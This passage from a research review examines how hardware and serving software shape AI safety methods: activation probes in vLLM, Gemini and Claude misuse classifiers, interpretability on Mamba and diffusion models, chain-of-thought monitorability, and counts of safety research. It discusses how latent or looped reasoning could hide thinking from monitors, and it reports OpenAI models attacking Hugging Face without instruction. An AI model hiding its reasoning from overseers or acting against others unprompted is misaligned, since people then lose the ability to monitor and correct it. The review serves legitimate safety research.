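Producing one token requires many short kernels, and launching them one at a time from the CPU can take a significant part of the total time (*Foundry*, 2026). CUDA graphs remove most of this delay by replaying a recording of the launches. vLLM makes its recordings at startup by running the model on dummy data (*Breaking the Ice*, 2026).

Most research tools read activations through hooks, small Python functions that PyTorch calls when a layer finishes. Replaying a CUDA graph runs no Python, so the hooks don't run. Undercurrent therefore switches CUDA graphs off, which slows the whole model. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a faster solution, which adds an operation that copies the chosen activations to a fixed memory address. The graph records this operation and repeats it at every step. If the copy fails to run, the user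 receives a fixed refusal, so a fault can't silently disable the check.

The same system has to work with prefix caching, in which the engine reuses stored results when several prompts begin with the same text. The engine doesn't recompute activations for the shared text, so a probe can't read them. The system instead reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, which vLLM always computes.

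The November 2026 version of vLLM Hook also builds its operations into the CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues say this adds only a small delay to text generation, but they give no measurements.

### ORIGAMI and the 20 methods

Before designing their system, ORIGAMI, Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods that read or change a model's internal state. The methods' purposes included refusing harmful requests, detecting false statements and improving reasoning. They classified seven methods as only reading the state, eight as always changing it, and five as changing it only when some condition holds.

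| Where the method acts | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| After the MLP | 12 |
| After both the MLP and the attention block | 1 |
| On vectors inside the attention block | 1 |
| On attention scores | 4 |
| On the router that chooses experts in a mixture-of-experts model | 2 |

FlashAttention is therefore an obstacle for four of the 20 methods. The other 16 use numbers that the engine already writes to memory, so they need only access to those numbers. Blum and colleagues don't explain how they chose the methods, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

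With ORIGAMI, a developer specifies in a few lines of Python which layers a method reads or changes and under what condition. One method compares the activations at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if they are similar enough, adds a second vector at layers 15 to 23 to make the model refuse. ORIGAMI inserts the necessary kernels before the engine records its CUDA graphs. Each kernel looks up which rows to act on in a small table at a fixed memory address, so a method can apply to one user and not another in the same batch. Turning a method off takes microseconds. Restarting vLLM to remove it would take 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, during which nobody would get an answer.

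ORIGAMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% across nine methods and four models. The next table compares it with three other tools on Llama-3.1-8B, with vLLM alone as the baseline.

| Tool | CUDA graphs | Increase in time between tokens | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI, simple steering or probing | Yes | 0.5–5.6% | 0.5–5.6% |
| EasySteer, simple steering | Yes | Close to ORIGAMI | Close to ORIGAMI |
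| EasySteer, split graph | Partly | Up to 68% | Up to 39% |
| EasySteer, four published methods | No | 148–510% | 56–82% |
| NNsight and TransformerLens, simple steering or probing | No | 154–494% | 85–99.8% |

ORIGAMI added at most 8% to the time between tokens on the four published methods that EasySteer ran without CUDA graphs. Steering only adds a vector to the activations, which takes almost no arithmetic in any of these tools, so nearly all of EasySteer's slowdown must come from giving up the engine's optimisations. The figures for NNsight and TransformerLens are less informative because these tools are designed for flexible experiments rather than for serving the public.

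Sparse autoencoders still slow down generation and use a lot of memory in ORIGAMI. One autoencoder increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. They add large matrix products and take memory that the engine would otherwise use for the KV cache, which stores keys and values from earlier tokens. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, and the engine could handle about 35 requests at once instead of 50. ORIGAMI can free that memory when an operator switches the autoencoders off, but it can't shrink the autoencoders themselves.

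But a monitor may not need the whole autoencoder. One set of rules in *Language Model Security Modules* uses 15 of an autoencoder's 262,144 features. If the autoencoder calculates each feature independently, as some types do, a program could compute only those 15.

### Stopping an answer in time

Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs during generation and can stop the answer, while an asynchronous probe takes its readings from a queue and only observes. vLLM generates at least one extra token before stopping, because its engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. If the engine has to wait for a slow inline probe, every user in the batch waits too.

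When an asynchronous probe is slower than the model, the operator must either lose readings or slow the model down. Khatri tested a probe that took about twice as long per reading as the model took per token. It missed about half of its readings when the software could drop them, and cut throughput by 53% when the software had to keep them all.

Khatri measured these effects only for GPT-2 on a laptop CPU, where eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the model's 47 milliseconds. If a GPU produced a token every 10 milliseconds, the same 1.28 milliseconds would add 13%, so the CPU results don't show that Undercurrent would slow a real service only slightly.

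### Faster engines for research

Researchers also benefit from tools that work inside serving engines, because ordinary research code is too slow for the largest models. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire used an inference server to reach tens of thousands of tokens a second, and at 30,000 the job takes about 28 hours.

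In its developers' test, *vLLM-Lens* collected activations about eight times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM alone. It can run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in under five minutes. The developers cite a study that found signs of awareness of being tested in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. Slow tools can therefore affect what researchers find as well as which methods they use. *vLLM-Lens* trades flexibility for speed, since it can read and change only the main vector.

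The largest models also have to be split across several GPUs, each holding a slice of every weight matrix. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) adapted steering and the logit lens to this arrangement in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*. The logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. An earlier tool, which they rebuilt for comparison, ran the model again for every layer. Their system saves the activations while the model generates its answer and converts them all at the end. Saving one vector per layer takes about 2 GB for 1,500 tokens from a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

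On Llama-3.1-8B with four GPUs, the new system cut the time to process 500 tokens from 833 seconds to 20. Most of this gain came from no longer repeating calculations, so it is weak evidence that hardware had limited use of the logit lens. Desai and colleagues also report about 20 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model. That figure needs confirmation, because one of the paper's speed tables still has a note to replace dummy values with measured ones.

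### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs on the public version of Gemini. Having a second language model read every prompt instead can double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as Gemini. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, because Gemini has already computed the activations it reads.

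The table shows some of their results. The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since real attacks are very rare.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Short harmful prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
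| Attention probe trained on long texts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |

Kramár and colleagues write in one place that a probe outperformed all the language models, but in these figures Flash and Pro have lower errors than any single probe. The best results came from having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash.

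Memory limits influenced the design of the probes. Gemini accepts texts of up to about a million tokens, and probes trained only on short texts often misjudged long ones. Training on long texts was difficult because their activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's TPUs. With a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers for each token, a million-token text would take up 8 GB. Moving the data in and out of memory made training 22 times as expensive.

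The team looked instead for designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. The probe they selected calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a long stretch of harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with language models, found another design. The hardware clearly influenced this safety team's research, and the measured loss in performance was small. AlphaEvolve's probe had an error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the one trained on long texts.

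### Anthropic's cascade of classifiers

Anthropic built a similar combination to block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system came to need less computation over several versions.

| System | Computation relative to the previous generation | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
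| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One language model reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a probe and a language model together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last saving came from replacing the third system's small language model, which read everything and used about 77% of the computation, with a probe that uses almost none. That leaves 23% of 27.8%, or 6.4%. The probe also passed on only 5.5% of the traffic, compared with about 10% before, which lowers the figure to 3.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computation for the service, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

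The refusal and traffic figures for the final system come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system evaluated real traffic without acting on the results. The deployment began in December 2025 and lasted a month.

A probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. On a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges, the probe did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the larger model's than the smaller model's did, so combining the probe with a language model worked better than combining the two language models.

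Serving software influenced one detail of the probe's design. During training, the probe's score was an average over the last 16 tokens. In deployment, Anthropic replaced this with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so the engine only has to store one number per conversation instead of 16. Cunningham and colleagues say they made the change for convenience and didn't try training with the moving average.

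Anthropic also uses a method that reads no activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a short instruction added after each of Claude's replies prompts it to assess the safety of the conversation. Prefix caching hides activations from some probes, but it makes self-assessment practical because the conversation is already in the KV cache, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few words. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

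### Convenience, value and lock-in

The probes, the cascades and self-assessment all reuse computation the model has already done, and they call a separate language model for only a small share of the traffic, if at all. The hardware lottery would explain this, but so would the need to save money. A company that checks every message has good reason to prefer a method that costs a ten-thousandth as much and makes only slightly more mistakes. Anthropic's probe also improved the accuracy of the language model it worked with, so convenience wasn't its only advantage.

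Google and Anthropic compared probes with language models, which serving engines already run well. Neither company published a comparison with a method that fits serving software badly, such as a monitor that reads attention scores, so we can't tell from these results whether a better but less convenient monitor exists.

The new tools are stronger evidence about whether such methods are permanently excluded. Once people wanted to run these methods on live models, small teams removed much of the barrier without a new chip or a large company's budget. Three researchers built ORIGAMI, and Blum and colleagues cite both Google's probes and Anthropic's cascade as reasons for building it. Khatri wrote the Undercurrent paper alone. vLLM Hook has three maintainers and began when a colleague asked, "Do your techniques work on vLLM?" Lin (2026) announced in *Introducing: interp-engine* that Neuronpedia,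 a platform for interpretability research, had released its own engine as open source in August.

Running probes inside serving software will take continued maintenance. Undercurrent reads undocumented parts of vLLM and supports only one minor version of it. ORIGAMI needs someone to mark the insertion points by hand for each new model design. An update to vLLM can break either tool, and vLLM's developers have less reason to prevent this while few of their users run probes.

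## Transfer experiments: safety methods on models other than standard transformers

Researchers have developed and tested most interpretability methods on transformers that generate text one token at a time, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. If companies moved to another design, some of those methods might stop working. This dependence matters for the hardware lottery because GPUs helped transformers spread. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), transformers replaced earlier recurrent networks because they handle links between distant words well and can train on every token of a text at once, whereas the older networks had to process tokens in order.

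Several alternatives to the standard transformer now exist. Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, summarise what they have read in a fixed-size block of numbers called the state, which they update at each token. Hybrids such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning mix Mamba layers with attention layers. Diffusion language models begin with a passage of random tokens and repeatedly revise all of it. Latent-reasoning models do some of their reasoning by passing activations, instead of text, from one step to the next.

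Mamba also had to run efficiently on GPUs. In simplified form, each layer updates its state by sₜ = aₜsₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where aₜ and bₜ depend on the layer's input but not on its state. Two updates in a row give s₂ = a₂a₁s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single update. A GPU can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function to the state at every token, so their updates generally can't be merged this way.

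### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

Paulo and colleagues tried three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. For the first, steering, they took pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour such as resisting shutdown and one not, and averaged the difference in the model's activations between them. Adding this average to the main vector should make the behaviour more likely. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, hardly changed in either model. The team could also steer Mamba through its state, but steering both the state and the main vector worked only slightly better than steering one.

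The second method, the tuned lens, trains a small linear map for each layer to predict the next word from that layer's activations. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

For the third test, the team fine-tuned models to answer questions falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", which the models answered truthfully. On hard questions that mentioned "Bob", the probes separated true from false with a score above 70%, where 50% is chance. Results for the transformer were similar.

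These methods probably transferred so easily because they mostly use the main vector that runs through the layers, which Mamba, RWKV and transformers all have. Mamba and RWKV also have a recurrent state, which has no equivalent in transformers, so tools designed for transformers don't analyze it.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured how much such a tool would miss. Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at one layer affect the final layer on average, and so which words those activations make the model more likely to use later. For example, if a prompt asks what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, the model has to identify Washington before it can answer "Canada", and the lens should find that intermediate idea. They fitted one lens to the main vector and another to the recurrent state. The table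 shows how well each lens recovered known intermediate ideas in Mamba-2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Main vector | State |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Facts that need several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

The state gave better results on all six types of task tested, although its score on poetry was only 0.101. In all four Mamba models, reading the state and the main vector together beat reading the main vector alone on at least five of the six. The transformer version, applied unchanged, would therefore have worked but missed much of what the model had computed. Adding the second lens was fairly simple, since it used the same 1,000 training passages as the first.

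Changing the models' reasoning was harder than reading it. If an edit replaces the intermediate idea "Brazil" with "Mexico" in a question about a country's language, the answer should become "Spanish", but the models often named the new country instead. The Mamba models had only 1.5 to 2.8 billion weights, so it is hard to tell how much of this failure comes from the architecture rather than weak reasoning. Wang and Reid also tested a Nemotron hybrid, but their lenses didn't cover the keys and values that its attention layers store.

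Four of the 20 methods in Blum and colleagues' survey read attention scores, so they can't be applied directly to a pure Mamba model, which has none. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) proposes a Mamba-specific replacement that measures how strongly each token can change the model's state and how strongly that state affects the output. Sparse autoencoders needed less adaptation for diffusion models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used the standard TopK type and trained separate versions for the positions the model still had to fill in and for the text already visible to it.

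### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the safety method that depends most on the transformer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and answers. It also works well with standard serving software, because the monitor only has to read text, not activations.

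In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from many organisations called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new but fragile opportunity. They expected the most dangerous tasks to require long planning, and argued that a transformer can't plan at length without writing some of the plan down.

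The argument depends on how information moves through the model. While a transformer processes a token, each layer can use results from lower layers, including those for earlier tokens, but not from higher ones. A 60-layer model therefore has 60 layers of consecutive computation to choose its next token. To compute for longer, it has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits.

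Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the model's calculation into simple operations that take at most two numbers each, then measure depth as the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. The chain ends wherever the model produces something people can read. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. Finding the shallowest possible version of a whole network is impractical, so the published figures are upper limits.

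In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the version with one billion weights can do at most 4,490 consecutive operations before it has to write something, and the version with 27 billion can do at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times as many weights but can do only about 2.6 times as many consecutive operations. Complexity theorists widely believe that calculations with few consecutive steps can't solve certain problems, including some kinds of planning, however many operations run in parallel.

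Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The table applies it to a hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens.

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
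| Standard model | 5,160 |
| Vectors twice as long | 5,400 |
| All layers run twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Activations fed back for 1,000 tokens | 5,160,000 |

Scaling up a standard transformer barely changes the depth, but feeding activations back into the model multiplies it by the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000.

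Depth is also closely related to speed on a GPU. A calculation is shallow if few of its steps have to wait for others, and this also lets a GPU train on all the tokens of a text in parallel. Mamba's merging shortcut keeps its depth low for the same reason. Here the hardware lottery seems to have helped safety, because it favoured designs that can't do much hidden step-by-step reasoning. But the match between low depth and GPU speed isn't exact. The open model Kimi-K3 uses Gated DeltaNets, recurrent layers with more complicated updates, and its depth per layer is significantly higher than in more standard models.

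### Hidden drafts in a diffusion model

Researchers can use diffusion models to test how much of a model's reasoning stays readable when its design changes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google DeepMind model that adapts the transformer Gemma 4 to diffusion. The model revises its draft up to 48 times, but typically 12 to 16. Between revisions, it passes on the draft's tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

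If people can't interpret those vectors, DiffusionGemma has a depth of up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. The figure falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times, if they can. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether a few readable words could replace each vector. When they kept only the words with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. In a separate sample of 800 user prompts, more than 85% of such words were either guesses at nearby final text or close in meaning to it, even in the first revisions.

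The team also compared how well a monitor could judge each model's behaviour from its written reasoning and answers. They used tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, where a monitor's score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of false ones it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores. This is encouraging, but DiffusionGemma writes long answers in several drafts and finishes each one before starting the next, so much of its reasoning was still in the usual order.

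Within a draft, the model can change earlier text after writing later text. Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. Its first confident answer was 9, which it changed to 8 after filling in the reasoning. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of the digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it. The finished text didn't contain the digit used in the calculation, so a monitor would have needed earlier versions of the draft to see it.

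Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma. Its vectors stay close to the embeddings of real words by design, and a model without that restriction, or with much more reinforcement learning, could be harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues don't count blends of words as readable text, so DiffusionGemma would probably count as deep under their stricter definition.

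### Reasoning in activations

Latent reasoning would remove a model's need to write down intermediate steps, but it has been hard to train efficiently. If each token's calculation starts from the final activations of the previous token, the model has to process text one token at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way around this. Their model writes ordinary tokens but also feeds the top layer's activations back into the bottom layer. During training, they process the whole text in parallel, shift the resulting activations one position to the right, and process the text again with those activations as extra input. In one schedule, 75% of batches got one pass, 22% got two and 3% got three. That averages 1.28 passes, so training takes very roughly 28% more computation. The model trained with three-pass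 batches remained stable for a thousand rounds of feedback, whereas without those batches it became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

The team's models had one billion weights and matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, often with shorter reasoning. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token and works with vLLM. It has so far worked only on small models, but it shows that better software can reduce the advantage that hardware gives readable reasoning, just as better software removed obstacles to private training and to probes.

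A milder version may already be in wide use. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's model Astra reveal less of its thinking. Kahn describes the technique as a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

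OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A factor of two is small compared with the depth that feeding activations back for thousands of tokens would allow. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report changes of this kind. Several experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

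Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, but say the cause is unclear. Looping is only one possible explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models also get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text. OpenAI expects its models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence for the same link. The depth limit restricts how many steps a model can take in a row, but a better model may do more with each step or find a shorter route. Keeping the standard transformer would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but not prevent it.

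If models did switch to latent reasoning, monitors would have to rely on activations. Some tools for reading them already exist. Wang and Reid had earlier used the Jacobian lens on looped transformers, and found that looping changed where they could read and edit concepts in the model. Engels and colleagues cite several studies that read latent reasoning with the logit lens. But these tools produce lists of words that someone has to interpret, which is harder than checking a written chain of thought directly. Outside evaluators who see only a model's text would lose access to the reasoning.

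### Chips built only for transformers

Chips that ran only transformers would be an extreme case of the specialisation that Yazdanbakhsh warns about. New algorithms can appear within weeks or months, but a new chip and its software take much longer. A company that had bought many transformer-only chips would have a strong financial reason to keep using transformers as long as the chips lasted.

Transformer-only chips would exclude some designs more than others. A chip with circuits only for attention and dense matrix products might run Mamba's state updates slowly or not at all. It could probably run a looped transformer, which only repeats existing layers, and the full-bandwidth transformer, which adds two matrix products per token. Such chips could therefore help keep probes and lenses designed for transformers usable, but they wouldn't guarantee that models keep reasoning in text.

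The designers of such a chip would decide whether probes could read its activations. The data would be small enough to copy out. One layer's vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 16 KB per token, so at 10,000 tokens a second the chip would have to copy about 164 MB a second, or 0.005% of an H100's memory bandwidth. But if the chip passed results straight from one layer to the next and had no instruction for copying them, nobody could add one afterwards. Small teams could write plugins for vLLM because it is software, but they might have to wait for the next generation of a chip. Adding a more flexible processor alongside the fixed circuits, as Yazdanbakhsh recommends, could also make it possible to run probes.

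A stable architecture helps safety research because researchers can reuse and improve the same tools from one generation of models to the next. New hardware could interrupt that. If a chip made it efficient to train models one token at a time, companies would have less reason to avoid deep recurrence, and monitoring written reasoning could become much less useful within a generation of models. Judging by the experiments on Mamba, probes, steering and lenses would probably still work with some adaptation. Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers track and report the depth of their models, which they can calculate from the planned design and training method before training begins.

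## Counts and surveys: which safety research gets done, and why

Capsule networks, weight-sparse transformers and private training are well documented partly because researchers had hardware or software trouble with them, so these cases can't show how common such trouble is. Counts of papers and researchers cover whole fields, which makes them better for detecting systematic neglect.

### Has AI research become narrower?

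If hardware favours a few kinds of method, AI research might cover a narrower range of topics as those methods take over. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for such a change in *A narrowing of AI research?*, citing Hooker's essay as one reason to expect it. They downloaded 1.84 million papers, dated up to August 2020, from a public preprint archive and picked out the AI papers by their subject labels and vocabulary. They then used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, based on which words tend to appear together, and discarded the topics that were too generic to be useful.

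They measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The second, Weitzman's measure, adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each has. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results:

diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

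Suppose a field has only two topics, neural networks and logic, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, counting the pair once. If neural networks have 90% of the papers, the index falls to 0.09. Weitzman's measure is the same in both cases, because logic still has some papers.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly rose too, but levelled off earlier. The pattern was broadly the same when Klinger and colleagues defined AI papers differently, used another topic model, or sampled the same number of papers from each year, though diversity declined in some versions.

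GPUs became the usual way to train neural networks after 2012, but the topics became more varied for about five years, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the hardware lottery. One explanation is that the topics include uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, as well as techniques, such as Bayesian inference. A single successful technique can create many new uses while it crowds out other techniques. There are some signs of crowding out, since topics typical of symbolic AI lost share and statistical methods outside deep learning lost a little. But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less work, because the field grew so fast that 60% of its papers appeared after 2018.

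### Companies and the price of computing

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers involving companies to all other papers. In random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, the company papers were less diverse by every measure they used.

The difference was less clear at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues analysed 188 of them in several ways to estimate how being a company affected the breadth of research. In all 12 estimates that used balance or the Rao-Stirling index, research was narrower at companies, but only three of these differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The organisations with the narrowest research included Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. These rankings have wide margins of error, but they suggest that commercial motives are not the only cause of narrow research.

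Companies wrote relatively more about GPU programming, recommendation systems and advertising, while universities wrote more about health, law and ethics. But companies also wrote relatively more about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. That is a safety topic, so industry's influence doesn't always draw attention away from safety.

Company research also has more influence. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others, and that companies carry out almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs. MIT Sloan summarised a *Science* paper in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how industry's role had grown.

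| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, led on benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

These figures end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and before most of the work on probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning. They are better evidence about the earlier developments that shaped the field than about what has happened since.

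Universities also had trouble getting GPUs. Demand from academics on Canada's national computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only about 20% of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the research showed rising costs were pushing academics out. This shortage is a separate problem from some methods running poorly on GPUs. A group with few GPUs can't train a large sparse autoencoder, even though most of the arithmetic is dense, but it can still train a linear probe on a small model or work on theory. The shortage should therefore favour methods that need little computation, whether or not they run efficiently.

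### Safety agendas and the computation they need

The most detailed recent count of safety research is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It sorts work published in the year to the end of November 2025 into about 70 research agendas, or groups of projects with similar aims or methods. For most agendas, it estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. The table pairs some of these estimates with the main kind of computation each agenda needs. The pairing is a rough interpretation, because Arb didn't sort the agendas by computation and many of them use several kinds.

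| Agenda | Main computation | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Ordinary training of language models | Over 500 |
| Capability evaluations | Running finished models | 100 or more |
| Red-teaming | Running finished models | 100 or more |
| Monitoring concepts | Reading activations | 50–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Reading activations or text | 10–50 |
| Sparse coding | Training dense encoders on activations | 50–100 |
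| Data attribution | Separate gradients for training examples | 30–60 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Formal models and proofs | 10–100 |
| Heuristic explanations | Mostly mathematics | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Mostly mathematics | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Mostly mathematics | 3 |

Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it further on feedback about its outputs. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and red-teaming looks for ways to make it misbehave. Sparse coding consists largely of work on sparse autoencoders. Guaranteed-safe AI aims to have AI systems produce outputs, such as code, with a guarantee that the outputs meet a formal specification.

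The three largest agendas run or train ordinary language models with standard software, as the hardware lottery would predict. The prediction fits smaller agendas less well. Data attribution is a poor fit for standard training code, yet it has 30 to 60 researchers, while work on lie detectors, which often need only a simple probe, has 10 to 50. Those ranges overlap so much that the two agendas could be the same size.

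Some agendas fit the hardware very well but have few researchers, so a good fit is evidently not enough to attract many people. Weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, uses ordinary fine-tuning and has 2 to 20 researchers. Testing whether models can hide messages in their text requires only finished models and has 1 to 10 researchers.

The mathematical agendas at the bottom of the table are the clearest problem for a hardware explanation. They need almost no GPU time, so chips and kernels don't hold them back, yet each has at most ten researchers. Together with three similar agendas, on self-modifying agents, the properties of powerful agents, and proofs that a safety process works in the limit, they have 12 to 53 researchers, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering of neural networks alone. Arb sometimes lists the same people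 under more than one agenda, so the true total for theory may be lower.

One small agenda, which Arb calls High-Actuation Spaces and estimates has 1 to 10 researchers, responds to dependence on GPUs. Its supporters point out that interpretability assumes AI will keep running as linear algebra on GPUs. They argue that probes and steering might not transfer to later systems if those ran on brain-like hardware. They want to use category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them, to describe a system's goals independently of how the machine works. The experiments on Mamba are mildly encouraging for probes, but they didn't test transfer to different hardware, because Mamba also runs on GPUs.

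### Work that the categories leave out

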